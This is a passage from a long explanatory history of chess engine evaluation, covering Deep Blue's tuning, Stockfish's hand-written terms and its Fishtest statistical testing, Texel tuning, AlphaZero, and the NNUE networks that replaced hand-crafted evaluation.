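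A network that only compares positions might rank them inconsistently, for example by rating A above B, B above C, and C above A. Tesauro prevented this by dividing the network into two identical halves. Each half reduced one position to a single number, and the network then compared the two numbers. Because numbers have a consistent order, the rankings did too. As a by-product, each half worked as an ordinary evaluation function.

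Tesauro trained the network on 400 games in which he had played both sides. On the largest and most difficult group of test positions, it chose his move 65 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for an earlier network that had learned to score individual moves. It also needed only about 300 weights, compared with the earlier network's 8,000. Adding intermediate layers didn't improve its choices, so the version he used was essentially a weighted sum, the same form as most hand-crafted chess evaluations.

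For Deep Blue, the training examples were expert moves from a database of games, and the aim was to make the evaluation prefer the expert's move more often. The team applied the method to a small group of weights for pawn shelter, which is the protection that pawns give the king behind them. With invented numbers, each comparison narrows the range of possible weights:

| | Gain from pushing the pawn in front of the king | Gain from the quiet alternative | Expert's choice | What this implies for the shelter penalty |
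|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 15 | 5 | Quiet move | More than 10 |
| Game 2 | 25 | 5 | Pawn push | Less than 20 |
| Game 3 | 18 | 4 | Quiet move | More than 14 |

A penalty between 14 and 20 agrees with all three experts. In real data, some experts make mistakes and others choose moves for tactical reasons, so no weight will satisfy every example. The training therefore searches for one that satisfies as many as possible.

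The training showed that Deep Blue's king safety weights had been too low in 1996, and the team raised them for the rematch. According to Gomboc and colleagues, later analysis confirmed that the change was important.

Deep Thought's tuner was built for almost the same purpose but was less successful. Pawn shelter may have been easier to tune because it involves only a few weights and matters in nearly every game with castled kings, so each weight had plenty of examples. A person had also already defined the features and chosen which ones to train, so the computer only had to find the weights.

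### Opening moves without reasons

In the opening, Deep Blue could use grandmasters' experience without turning it into features. The team had written a conventional opening book of only a few thousand positions, and they supplemented it with an "extended book", which a program built from a database of 700,000 games. For each of several million positions from roughly the first 30 moves, the program scored the moves that players had chosen.

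A move scored higher if many players had chosen it, especially strong ones, and if it had led to good results. Recent moves counted for more because the players probably knew the earlier games. The score also reflected the exclamation and question marks that commentators use for good and bad moves. Deep Blue added the resulting bonus or penalty to the move's score in its own search. The bonus was at most half a pawn, so the search could still reject a popular move if it found a better one. When the bonus was unusually large, Deep Blue could play the move without searching.

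In the second game of the 1996 match, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its ordinary opening book. The extended book still kept it to established moves until Kasparov played a new move after move 13. Nobody had needed to program in the reasons those moves were good, though people had decided which facts about a move should count and how to combine them.

This worked because a computer can easily tell whether two positions are identical. In an abandoned experiment with Flash, the team had tried to extend the same idea to positions that were only similar. After the opening, nearly every position is new, so Deep Blue had to rely on its features and their weights.

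### Ten games with a slowed chip

In early 1997, a hardware fault let the team compare Deep Blue with commercial programs at about the same speed. They were testing a single chip at 70 per cent of its normal clock rate, and the fault reduced its efficiency to between 10 and 20 per cent. The chip searched roughly 140,000 to 350,000 positions a second, or 7 to 14 per cent of its usual speed. Hsu says this was about as fast as the fastest commercial program on a good personal computer. The slowed chip played ten games against two of the top commercial programs and won them all.

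Hsu concluded with about 95 per cent confidence that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger in games between machines. The arithmetic is sound, because a program with a 200-point lead would win ten games in a row only about 6 per cent of the time if there were no draws, and even less often with draws. But the calculation treats the games as independent, and Hsu noticed that his chips repeatedly exploited the same serious positional weaknesses in the commercial programs. If one weakness decided several games, the ten wins are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

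The team played another 30 games with a single chip or with Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version of the machine. Its programs scored 95 per cent over all 40 games, which Hsu converts to a lead of 300 to 500 rating points. He warned that this figure had no bearing on real playing strength, again because the commercial programs kept failing in the same way.

The ten games are still better evidence for Deep Blue's evaluation than Friedel's comparison with Fritz, because speed can't explain the result. Hsu's remark about positional weaknesses also suggests that the chip won because it evaluated positions better. But two programs that examine the same number of positions may examine very different ones. The chip could follow checks as well as captures at the end of a line, and Deep Blue's software extended the search when one side had to answer a series of threats. Campbell and colleagues found that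 these extensions typically reduced the full machine's ordinary search depth by two plies, which the team thought worthwhile. On the other hand, the chip lacked the standard table of positions already searched, which usually saves a program a lot of work.

The result could therefore have come from better evaluation, better search or both. To find out which, the team would have had to change only the evaluation, as Schaeffer and Marsland did with Phoenix. For example, it could have replayed the ten games with most of the positional weights set to zero.

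The games also don't show that a commercial programmer should have copied the evaluation, because Deep Blue's chip could use it with almost no loss of speed. Hsu estimates that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position. At 40,000 instructions per position, a 180-megahertz processor that completed one instruction per cycle would process about 4,500 positions a second, which is 30 to 80 times fewer than the slowed chip. By the earlier estimate that each extra ply multiplies the work by 5.5, its search would be two to two and a half plies shallower.

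Four years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu judged that their tuning of its evaluation function, by hand and by computer, had been far from complete.

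## Stockfish and the testing of evaluation terms by mass play

Testing one change to Deep Blue by playing games would have taken about 500 days. In 2013 Stockfish's developers began using volunteers' computers to play test games, and they were soon testing changes whose effect on playing strength was a fraction of what the Deep Blue team could have detected. By 2020 they had probably tested their hand-crafted evaluation more thoroughly than anyone had tested one before.

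### The evaluation in 2020

Stockfish 11 and 12 both came out in 2020. Their hand-crafted evaluation added up eleven groups of terms:

| Group | An example of what it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | A knight, 781 points in the middlegame and 854 in the endgame |
| Piece placement | A knight in the centre scores more than one in a corner |
| Imbalance | Two bishops together are worth more than twice one bishop |
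| Pawn structure | Isolated, backward and doubled pawns |
| Individual pieces | A rook on an open file |
| Mobility | The squares each piece can usefully reach |
| Threats | An attack on an undefended piece |
| Passed pawns | How far the pawn has advanced and what stands in its way |
| Space | Room behind and around the central pawns |
| King safety | Attacks on the squares around the king |
| Winnability | Pawns on both sides of the board, which make a lead easier to convert |

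Nearly every term has a middlegame value and an endgame value. The program adds these up separately to get two totals, M and E, and then blends them according to how many pieces are left:

score = (M × p + E × (128 − p)) / 128

The phase, p, depends on the total value of all the pieces except pawns and kings. It is 0 when that total is 3,915 or less, 128 when it is 15,258 or more, and rises linearly between those limits. The Chess Programming Wiki calls this a tapered evaluation, and it keeps the score from jumping when an exchange turns a middlegame into an endgame. The program also scales down the endgame part of the score in endings that are often drawn, such as those with opposite-coloured bishops.

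For mobility, the program counts the squares that a piece attacks, leaving out those that an enemy pawn attacks and those occupied by its own king, its queen or a pawn that is blocked or has barely advanced. It then looks the number up in a table. These are some of the entries for a rook in Stockfish 12:

| Squares | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegame | −60 | 3 | 11 | 40 | 48 | 62 |
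| Endgame | −78 | 39 | 99 | 134 | 164 | 172 |

In the endgame, the first five squares of a rook's mobility add 177 points, and the next nine add only 73. Turing's rule, which took the square root of the number of moves, also rewarded each additional move less than the one before.

In the rook position used earlier for Shannon's formula, White's rook on d1 had twelve moves and Black's on a8 had five. Stockfish leaves out d6, which Black's c-pawn attacks, so it credits White's rook with eleven squares. White's lead is 37 points in the middlegame and 65 in the endgame. With only two rooks left, p is 0 and the full 65 counts, about a third of a pawn. Shannon's formula gave 0.7 of a pawn for the difference in mobility. If each side had a queen and two rooks, p would be 70 and the two values would blend to about 50. Both counts include d8, where Black would take the rook.

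Stockfish's other rook terms were much simpler than Deep Blue's 192-entry table. In the middlegame, Stockfish 12 gave a rook 48 points on an open file and 19 on a half-open one, with smaller values in the endgame. It had no bonus for a rook behind a lever.

To score king safety, Stockfish added up "danger" points for attacks near the king, safe checks and weak squares, and subtracted 873 points if the attacker had no queen. If the total exceeded 100, the program squared it and divided by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty. A danger of 500 gave a penalty of 61 points, and a danger of 1,000 gave 244. The penalty for two threats together could therefore be far larger than the sum of their separate penalties, an effect that a plain weighted sum can't express.

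Rules this intricate can have unintended effects. Part of the king safety code measured the distance from the king to its nearest pawn, and it scored a king with no pawns above a king whose pawns were far away. As protonspring (2020) pointed out in *Dev Builds » 20200418-1329*, this might have led Stockfish to give up pawns to raise its king safety score.

### Fishtest

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, wrote Fishtest, the engine's testing system. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it started in early 2013 and by June 2018 had 1,130 people lending computer time and 162 developers testing ideas. A contributor submits a change to the code, and the volunteers' machines play the new version against the current one. If the new version passes in fast games, typically 10 or 15 seconds a side plus a fraction of a second per move, it has to pass again in games of about a minute a side.

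Grandmasters' opinions had no special weight in this system, and contributors didn't have to explain why an idea was good. However, Stockfish's *Creating my first test* warns that passing the tests doesn't guarantee acceptance and that a change that adds a lot of complexity must show a big benefit.

The system needed so many computers because small gains are hard to detect. Between two nearly equal programs, one Elo point changes the expected score per game by only 0.00144, so two points change it by 0.00288. If half the games end in draws, a single result of 0, ½ or 1 varies around the average with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.25), or 0.354. For n independent games, the 95 per cent margin of error on the average is:

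1.96 × 0.354 / √n

This margin shrinks to 0.00288 only when n reaches about 58,000. Measuring the difference to within one Elo point instead of two takes four times as many games. At ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, 58,000 games would take one processor core about three weeks. At Deep Blue's four hours a game, they would take 26 years.

The developers' figures agree with this arithmetic. VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, gives a margin of error of about 3 Elo for tests of 20,000 games. The formula gives 3.4 Elo if half the games are draws, and a smaller margin if more of them are.

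### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A fixed number of games wastes time on ideas that are obviously bad. Fishtest instead uses a sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, which can stop at any point:

1. The developers set two hypotheses, for example that the change gains nothing and that it gains a stated number of Elo points.
2. As results come in, the system calculates how probable they would be under each hypothesis.
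3. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities, called the log-likelihood ratio or LLR.
4. If the LLR reaches 2.94, the change passes. If it falls to −2.94, the change fails. Otherwise the games continue.

The limit is the natural logarithm of 19, the ratio of 0.95 to 0.05. At that point the results are about 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. Stopping there keeps the chance of a wrong decision to about 5 per cent if either hypothesis is exactly true.

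When the difference is small, the LLR is approximately:

LLR ≈ N × (s₁ − s₀) × (x − (s₀ + s₁)/2) / v

Here N is the number of games, s₀ and s₁ are the expected scores under the two hypotheses, x is the actual average score, and v is the variance of a single result. The LLR rises if x is above the midpoint between s₀ and s₁ and falls if it is below.

In February 2015 Stockfish gained a bonus for pawns that can safely advance and attack an enemy piece. *Dev Builds » 20150203-0319* (Geschwentner, 2015) records 6,841 wins, 6,546 losses and 26,722 draws in the long test. The average score over these 40,109 games was 0.50368, with a variance of 0.0834. The test compared hypothesised gains of 0 and 6 points on a different Elo scale that Fishtest used then. At this rate of draws, 6 of those points equal about 3.3 ordinary Elo points, so the expected scores under the two hypotheses are s₀ = 0.5 and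 s₁ = 0.5048. The LLR formula then gives 2.95, which matches the record. The measured gain was about 2.6 ordinary Elo points.

Fishtest now plays each opening twice with colours reversed and analyses the two games as a pair. If an opening strongly favours White, each program will tend to win once, and treating those as two independent results exaggerates the noise. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* says pairing leads to "a substantial saving of testing resources". The saving depends on the openings. In the test results for a passed-pawn change from March 2020, pairing reduces the variance by only 3 or 4 per cent.

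That change shows how long a test can run. With it, Stockfish stopped counting a pawn as passed if a pawn of the same colour stood in front of it on the same file. Few players would dispute this, but *Dev Builds » 20200329-1748* (Vizvezdenec, 2020) reports that the change needed 215,296 fast games and 74,050 slower ones to pass. The measured gain was 0.8 Elo in the fast games and 1.8 in the slower ones.

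None of these records gives the share of all proposals that passed. But the limits used in March 2020 are enough to calculate the chances for a change of a given value, assuming it gains the same amount at both speeds:

| True gain in Elo | Passes fast test | Passes slow test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12% | 6% |
| 1 | 81% | 50% | 41% |
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 97% |

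If 90 out of 100 ideas were worthless and the other ten were each worth one Elo point, four or five ideas would pass testing, nearly all of them good, and about six good ideas would fail. A useful feature could therefore be rejected, especially if its benefit was small or rare.

Contributors retried ideas that had narrowly failed. *Dev Builds » 20200617-0535* (Nicolet, 2020) describes a small bonus for pawns on a4, h4, a6 and h6. Malcolm Campbell had first tried the bonus on the h-file alone, and it almost passed the slow test. A version that included the a-file passed. A month earlier, Nicolet had combined two changes that had each narrowly failed. Retrying is reasonable when a good idea has only a 41 per cent chance of passing, but every new version also gives a worthless idea another chance to pass by luck.

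Developers could also propose removing a feature. This test was easier to pass because the shorter program only had to be about as strong as the old one. Next Chess Move's *Retire candidate passed pawns* describes one such change. Stockfish had given half the usual bonus to pawns that were likely to become passed, and the new version treated them as already passed. Under that test's limits, a feature worth half an Elo point would have had about a one in four chance of being removed.

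Some decisions were later reversed. Softpedia's *What's new in Stockfish Chess Engine 19062709 Development* lists the August 2018 removal of a term for having pawns on both sides of the board, after "a barrage of tests". Stockfish 12 included the term again.

### Lyudmil Tsvetkov's rules

Lyudmil Tsvetkov, a Bulgarian chess player, posted more than 6,000 messages on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers. Many proposed new evaluation terms for Stockfish, with definitions, diagrams and values in centipawns. Unlike the players whom Meyer-Kahlen and Friedel had asked, he could write his judgement down as rules. He didn't write the code himself, so each idea depended on a programmer taking it up.

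| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bonus for levers far up the board | Passed both Fishtest stages |
| Bonus for safe pawn pushes that attack a piece | Passed both stages and became part of Stockfish in 2015 |
| Lower scores in closed positions | Stockfish's developers tested several versions, apparently without passing the slow test |
| Bonus for a particular attacking formation | A programmer tested it privately, and it didn't produce the intended attack |
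| Bonus for passed pawns on neighbouring files | A similar change had failed about a year earlier, as Tsvetkov remembered it |
| Eight rules for doubled pawns | The author of another engine saved them to test later |

A programmer called Reuven, who posted as "rap", printed out positions where the lever bonus applied and found that the pawn usually disappeared within a move or two. Tsvetkov looked through games and found that most levers lasted between one and eight plies, but some lasted 20 and one lasted 40. He then doubted that the bonus would help an engine as good at tactics as Stockfish. Reuven tried again anyway, and he and Tsvetkov report in *Advanced levers* that it passed. Stockfish 6, released in January 2015, had a bonus for levers on the fifth and sixth ranks that is very probably this one. It was gone by version 12.

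Reuven concluded that "with SPRT human intuition is useless and sometimes misleading." Tsvetkov's wrong guess about his own idea fits this, but he had still come up with the idea by intuition. He just couldn't predict which of his ideas would gain Elo.

#### Precise rules that were not precise enough

Thomas Petzke, the author of the engine iCE, asked Tsvetkov about doubled pawns because they are only sometimes a weakness. Tsvetkov replied that there was "nothing easier" and gave a base penalty of 20 centipawns for a doubled pawn. The penalty rises by 25 per cent if an enemy pawn stands on the same file and falls by 25 per cent if none does. It rises by 50 per cent if the pawn is isolated. Other rules cover blocked pawns, pawns on the edge and the neighbouring files.

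Tsvetkov's rules would leave a programmer unsure how to score some doubled pawns. They adjust the basic penalty of 20 whether or not there is an enemy pawn on the file, so it should never apply unchanged. Yet in his first diagram he gives a penalty of 20 to a doubled pawn on b3 with no enemy pawn on its file, and in his second he gives the same pawn 15, although the file still has no enemy pawn. The first diagram also has an isolated doubled pawn on e5 with no enemy pawn on its file. By his rules it should get both the increase and the reduction, but he gives it the full 30.

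Tsvetkov may have had good reasons for treating these pawns differently, but the rules did not include those reasons. He probably judged each diagram as a whole and then explained the number with whichever rule seemed most relevant.

Closed positions caused similar trouble. Tsvetkov wanted Stockfish to reduce its score when many pawns were blocked, since extra material is hard to use in such positions. In Tsvetkov's *Stuck*, a position counts as closed if at least six pawns are blocked, including three on the c- to f-files. Six blocked pawns reduce the score by 10 per cent and seven by 20 to 30 per cent. Eight reduce it by half, or to zero if the leading side is less than two pawns ahead.

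Marco Costalba, one of Stockfish's founders, had by then written code to detect closed positions based on an earlier definition. The code flagged a position with two half-open files, and bob, AdminX and other forum members objected in *Tuning* that it was nowhere near closed. Costalba narrowed the test to pawns in a diagonal chain, and Tsvetkov called the result "perfect".

Tsvetkov also wanted a king penalty in such positions, which he said favoured Black. Costalba asked how the program could determine which side a closed position favoured. In reply, another contributor, Joerg Oster, suggested that it depended on where the pawn chain pointed, and Tsvetkov said that Oster had understood the idea better than he had. Costalba submitted some tests, warning that the weights were probably wrong. Tsvetkov's later remarks imply that no version had passed the slow test.

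#### The right complaint with the wrong cause

Tsvetkov drew many of his proposals from games that Stockfish had lost. After one in which it gave up a knight for two pawns, he concluded that it undervalued knights and bishops against pawns in the middlegame. Another forum member, jhellis3, replied that Stockfish was already losing before the sacrifice and that it valued these pieces at more than four pawns each. When jhellis3 broke the score down, the material term looked right, at about two pawns in White's favour. The king safety term was offsetting this advantage, so Tsvetkov had noticed a suspicious score but blamed the wrong term.

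Tsvetkov also asked why a bonus for doubled rooks didn't work in Stockfish, even though the engine lost games to opponents who doubled rooks on an open file. Shannon had put doubled rooks on his list in 1950, and Deep Blue's table had entries for them. Tsvetkov suspected that the new term overlapped with something already in the program. The overlap may be with the mobility count, which includes squares a rook could reach through another rook of its own colour, so doubled rooks already get some credit. The lost games are weak evidence that the bonus was missing, because he would also have needed to look at games in which doubled rooks achieved nothing.

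A dispute over passed pawns involved the same kind of overlap. Tsvetkov wanted a bonus for two passed pawns on neighbouring files even when neither protected the other. In *Improving SF passer code*, Costalba answered that Stockfish's existing penalty for isolated pawns had the same effect. The two terms are not quite equivalent, since a passed pawn with an ordinary pawn beside it also escapes the penalty. But they overlap so much that any extra gain would be small, and Fishtest is least reliable for small gains. Tsvetkov predicted that the idea would fail because "nothing works" on the framework.

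#### A good position that the engine could not use

In April 2015 a programmer called vincenegri tested a bonus for one of Tsvetkov's attacking formations. White's pawns on e5 and g5 cramp Black's king and give a white knight a strong square on f6, which Tsvetkov called a "hotspot". In one game the bonus led Stockfish into such a position. Vincenegri thought the position "should play itself", with White putting a knight on f6 and opening the h-file. Stockfish instead castled kingside, moving its rook off the h-file, and the game was drawn.

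The game allowed each side nine seconds plus a twentieth of a second per move, and Stockfish had spent 0.22 seconds on castling. Another member, Louis Zulli, ran it on the same position for 12 minutes. It then found a plan to bring a knight to f6, though it still scored White's advantage at only about a quarter of a pawn. In *Couple more ideas*, Tsvetkov and vincenegri agree that a formation that needs a long plan gains nothing in testing if the program can't find the plan in the time available, even if the formation is good.

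Tsvetkov thought this explained half of the failures of sensible terms in Stockfish. He had no way to establish that figure, but the mechanism is real. Fishtest measures whether a term helps a particular program, with its existing evaluation and search, to beat a nearly identical program in fast games. A term that helped only in slow games, or only against people who play for locked positions, could be correct and still fail. The longer second test reduces this problem, but a minute a side is still much faster than tournament play. Vincenegri saw no alternative, because slower games would have meant playing too few.

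### How differently authors chose

Independent programmers arrived at different lists of features, which suggests that chess itself does not dictate which ones matter. The manual for GNU Chess, a free engine, lists little in *9.6.7 Evaluation function* beyond material, mobility, drawish endings, passed pawns and a pawn shelter it calls "some sort of a simplistic king-safety feature".

In 2011 the International Computer Games Association investigated whether Vasik Rajlich had copied from Fruit, an engine whose code was public, when he wrote Rybka. As part of the case, the mathematician Mark Watkins compared the evaluation functions of nine engines feature by feature and judged how closely each pair matched. Fruit and Rybka overlapped far more than other pairs did. The association disqualified Rybka and took away its world titles.

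Rajlich's defenders objected that Watkins had chosen the features and scored the matches by hand, knowing which pair was under suspicion. They also argued that programmers are free to reuse published ideas, and that two programs can share a feature but compute and weight it differently. These objections weaken the accusation against Rajlich more than the finding that the other engines differed widely. A bias towards finding Rybka guilty would not obviously make unrelated programs look more different than they were, but it could if the list of features came mainly from Fruit, because features that other programmers had invented would then count for too little.

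The differences suggest that many combinations of features can support a strong program, though not that every list was equally good. Different combinations may work because features overlap and the search makes up for some of what is missing.

### Fitting the weights to results

In January 2014 Peter Österlund, the author of an engine called Texel, described a way to set weights without playing a match for every change. The evaluation should predict who will win. Chess Programming Wiki's *Texel's Tuning Method* gives the recipe. The engine plays 64,000 very fast games against itself, and the programmer saves every position except those from the opening book and those where the engine had already found a forced mate. This gives about 8.8 million positions. The average error is:

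E = (1/N) × Σ (Rᵢ − σ(qᵢ))²

σ(q) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Kq/400))

Rᵢ is the result of the game that position i came from: 1 if White won, ½ for a draw and 0 if Black won. The score qᵢ is the engine's evaluation in centipawns after it has followed any captures. The function σ turns that score into an expected result, as the Elo formula does for a rating difference. The programmer first finds the K that minimises the error with the existing weights, then keeps it fixed. With K = 1, a score of +100 gives an expected result of 0.64.

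The constant needs fitting because engines use different scales. *pawn advantage in ice* (2014) reports that the usual curve didn't suit iCE, and that the best curve changed with the set of positions.

The program then adjusts the weights by hill-climbing, one point at a time, until no single change lowers E. Suppose ten positions all score +100, including 40 points for a rook on an open file, and White went on to win four of the games, draw four and lose two. The average result is 0.60, a little below the prediction:

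| Rook bonus | Score | Predicted result | Error E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +100 | 0.640 | 0.1416 |
| 20 | +80 | 0.613 | 0.1402 |
| 10 | +70 | 0.599 | 0.1400 |

The tuner would lower the bonus to about 10. Nearly all of the error would remain, because no evaluation can predict the result of an individual game from such positions. The useful signal is in the third or fourth decimal place, so the method needs a lot of data. The data also contain less information than the number of positions suggests, because each game supplies about 137 positions that all share one result.

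Deep Thought's tuner had tried to match grandmasters' moves. Österlund used the game's result as the target instead, so nobody had to assume that an expert was right. Miguel Ballicora had proposed something similar for his engine Gaviota in 2009, but the Chess Programming Wiki credits Österlund's post with making the idea popular. In *Texel's Tuning Method*, Österlund says a big advantage of the method is that it can adjust several hundred weights at once in a reasonable time.

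Weights that predict game results well can still lead an engine to choose bad moves. A rook often reaches the seventh rank because its side is already winning. If no other feature accounts for that lead, the tuner overvalues the rook's position, and the engine may then put a rook there when doing so achieves nothing. Programmers therefore played test games with the new weights before trusting them.

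Fishtest tunes weights through play, using simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which changes all the chosen weights at once by small random amounts. One version of the engine gets the changes and its opponent gets their opposites. The system then moves every weight slightly towards the winner's values and repeats the process with new random changes. A single pair of games gives almost no information about any one weight, but the helpful changes accumulate over tens of thousands of games. GuardianRM (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180812-1640*, used massive automatic tuning to find a bonus for the number of pawns that doesn't rise in equal steps, which few people would have worked out by hand.

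Other researchers tuned the weights with genetic algorithms, which treat a complete set of weights as an individual. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random sets, scores each one, and builds the next generation by combining weights from the best, with occasional random changes. If one parent has a good weight for bishops and another has a good weight for passed pawns, some of their offspring will inherit both. Omid David, Moshe Koppel, Nathan Netanyahu and Jaap van den Herik first scored each set by how often a program using it chose the same move as a grandmaster, and then had the best sets play each other. Starting from random numbers, they evolved weights that played at the level of strong hand-tuned programs. Matching grandmasters' moves improved the random weights quickly, and the games then corrected errors that remained after imitation.

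### The work left for people

All of these methods adjust the weights of features that somebody has already defined. Like Quinlan's algorithm, they can't supply a missing one.

People therefore still had to think of features, write tests for them, and decide how much detail to keep. In September 2013 Costalba replaced a long piece of code that accurately worked out whether a pawn could be stopped from promoting. The new code, which Costalba (2013) calls "statistically based" in *Dev Builds » 20130916-0657*, just gave a bonus according to how far the most advanced passed or nearly passed pawn had got. A chess teacher would have preferred the old rule, but the evaluation didn't need its precision because the search could usually supply it.

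By 2020, an author's explanation of a term had little influence on whether Stockfish adopted it. This made the project better at choosing between ideas than at understanding them. A successful test showed that a term with a given weight helped, but not whether it helped for the reason its author had in mind or because it made up for an error elsewhere. Reuven thought his lever bonus might have passed only because Stockfish undervalued advanced pawns in general, in which case someone would later find that the program played just as well without it.

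## How trained networks replaced hand-written evaluation

In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI research company, announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish using a neural network instead of a hand-written evaluation. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a different kind of neural network to their program, and three years later they deleted the hand-written evaluation.

### AlphaZero

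AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random moves, "given no domain knowledge except the game rules", and within 24 hours reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. It used no list of features and no human games. DeepMind used the self-play games to train a large neural network that estimates who will win from a position and suggests which moves to examine.

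AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search instead of alpha-beta. DeepMind's David Silver and colleagues (2018) describe this search, which explores one line at a time. At each position it favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network gives a high probability, and that have led to good positions so far. The large network was slow, and ChessBase reports that Stockfish examined roughly 900 positions for every one AlphaZero did.

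In the first match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish 8 and drew the other 72. According to chess24, critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory to store positions it had already searched, ran on an unusual number of processor cores, and had to spend one minute on every move, so it couldn't save time for difficult positions.

DeepMind answered most of these criticisms with a 1,000-game match, with three hours a side plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 cores, as in the computer championship, with 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions. DeepMind (2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. Its score of 57 per cent equals a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half its lead in the first match. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. Stockfish won a substantial number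 of its games as White when it used the book, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*.

Stockfish and AlphaZero each had 44 ordinary processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four of Google's specialised chips. DeepMind said each chip ran a network about as fast as a commercial graphics card. Klein writes that AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for long-term advantages that common engines couldn't find, which suggests that it judged positions better. But the programs also differed in search and hardware, so the match can't show how much better evaluation alone would have helped Stockfish.

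### A network for an ordinary search

An alpha-beta search has to score millions of positions, far too many for a network like AlphaZero's. In 2018 Yu Nasu designed a much smaller network for shogi engines, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), which runs on an ordinary processor. It replaces the evaluation function, taking a position and returning a single number, so the rest of the search can stay the same.

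The first Stockfish network had simple inputs. Each was 1 if a particular piece was on a particular square and the king was on a particular square, and 0 otherwise. There were 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece (five for each colour) and 64 squares for that piece, which made 40,960 inputs. The network used one such set for White's king and another for Black's. No input represented an open file, an isolated pawn or mobility.

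Pairing every piece with a king lets the network value the piece differently depending on where the king is. A white queen on h5 is usually more dangerous to a black king on g8 than to one on b8, and the network has a separate input with its own weights for each pairing.

#### Why a move costs so little

For each king, the network keeps 256 running totals, which programmers call the accumulator. Every input has 256 weights, one for each total. In *Stockfish NNUE*, Ronald de Man, who moved the network to another version of the engine, explains that the totals are simply the sum of the weights of the active inputs, plus a list of starting values:

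a = b + Σ wᵢ

Here a is the list of totals, b is the list of starting values, and wᵢ is the list of weights for input i. The sum covers only the inputs that equal 1.

The rook position used earlier for Shannon's formula has 12 pieces and pawns besides the kings, so only 12 of the 40,960 inputs are active for each king. If White's rook moves from d1 to d7, the input for a rook on d1 switches off and the one for a rook on d7 switches on. The program subtracts the weights for the first input, adds those for the second, and does the same for the other king, without recomputing anything for the other 11 pieces.

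| Calculation in the rook position | White's king | Black's king | Additions and subtractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from scratch | 12 inputs | 12 inputs | 6,144 |
| Rook moves to an empty square | 2 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Rook captures a pawn | 3 | 3 | 1,536 |
| White's king moves to an empty square | 12 | 0 | 3,072 |

With all 30 pieces and pawns other than the kings on the board, a calculation from scratch takes 15,360 additions, while an update after a quiet rook move takes 1,024. A king move takes the most work because it changes every input tied to that king. Alpha-beta search suits incremental updating because it goes through the tree one move at a time, so each position differs only slightly from the one before.

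The network then combines the 512 totals into 32 numbers, those into another 32, and those into the score. This takes about 17,400 multiplications of small whole numbers, and a modern processor can do many of them at once.

Between these layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this step, the calculation would reduce to one weighted sum. Suppose one of the totals starts at −20, gains 20 if a white queen is on h5 with Black's king on g8, and gains another 20 if a white knight is on g5. The total is zero if only one of these conditions is met and 20 if both are. The network can therefore reward a combination without rewarding either part, which a weighted sum can't do. Stockfish's old king safety rule achieved something similar by squaring its danger points, but a person had decided in advance which features should interact.

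Deep Blue had about 8,000 evaluation features, while the network's first layer alone has about 10.5 million weights, too many for anyone to set by hand.

### What the network learned from

The first Stockfish networks learned from the hand-crafted evaluation. The developers had Stockfish search millions of positions to a moderate depth and recorded the scores. A training program then adjusted the network's weights so that the network would give nearly the same scores without searching.

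Suppose a position has equal material but one of White's pawns will fall in six plies. A hand-written evaluation might score it as level, while a search of eight plies returns −100. The network learns to associate such positions with −100, so it can often recognise a weak pawn before the search has found a way to win it. *Chess AI* (2021) calls the network a "search depth multiplier" for this reason. But the network learns only what usually happens, so the search still has to work out the exceptions.

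The first networks therefore still relied on human chess knowledge, unlike AlphaZero. They had no named features, but they were trained to reproduce scores that came from combining a search with features people had written and tested.

Later recipes brought in the results of games. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021), the target is a mixture with a setting of 0.8:

target = 0.8 × expected result from the search score + 0.2 × actual result

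The curve from Texel's method converts a score of +100 to an expected result of 0.64. The target combines this with the game's result, so it is 0.71 if White went on to win and 0.51 if White lost. Österlund had used only the game's result, which is noisy for a single position. The search score is much steadier, but it repeats any mistakes in the evaluation behind it.

Using the same recipe, the developers trained a network on one set of positions for 350 passes, then trained the version that played best on a second set for up to 600 more. They chose that version by having the networks play games with a search of 20,000 positions a move. They also set the training program to skip unsuitable positions, such as those with a capture or check to deal with, much as Shannon had wanted to score only quiet ones.

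The scores used to train Stockfish's networks now come from a network that learned through self-play instead of from the hand-crafted evaluation. The team behind Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that follows AlphaZero's approach, supplied billions of positions for the network in Stockfish 14. In their notes for version 17, the Stockfish developers called Leela's data "essential for training our NNUE networks". For Stockfish 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions and had a Leela network rescore all of them.

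### The gain in August 2020

On 6 August 2020 the developers added NNUE to Stockfish. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* gives two test matches between the program with the network and the program with the old evaluation:

| Time for each side | Games | Won | Lost | Drawn | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 a move | 60,000 | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 92.8 ± 2.1 |
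| 20 seconds plus 0.2 a move, eight processor threads | 40,000 | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

The network gained about 35 times as many points as the 2015 bonus for pawn pushes that attack a piece, which had gained about 2.6.

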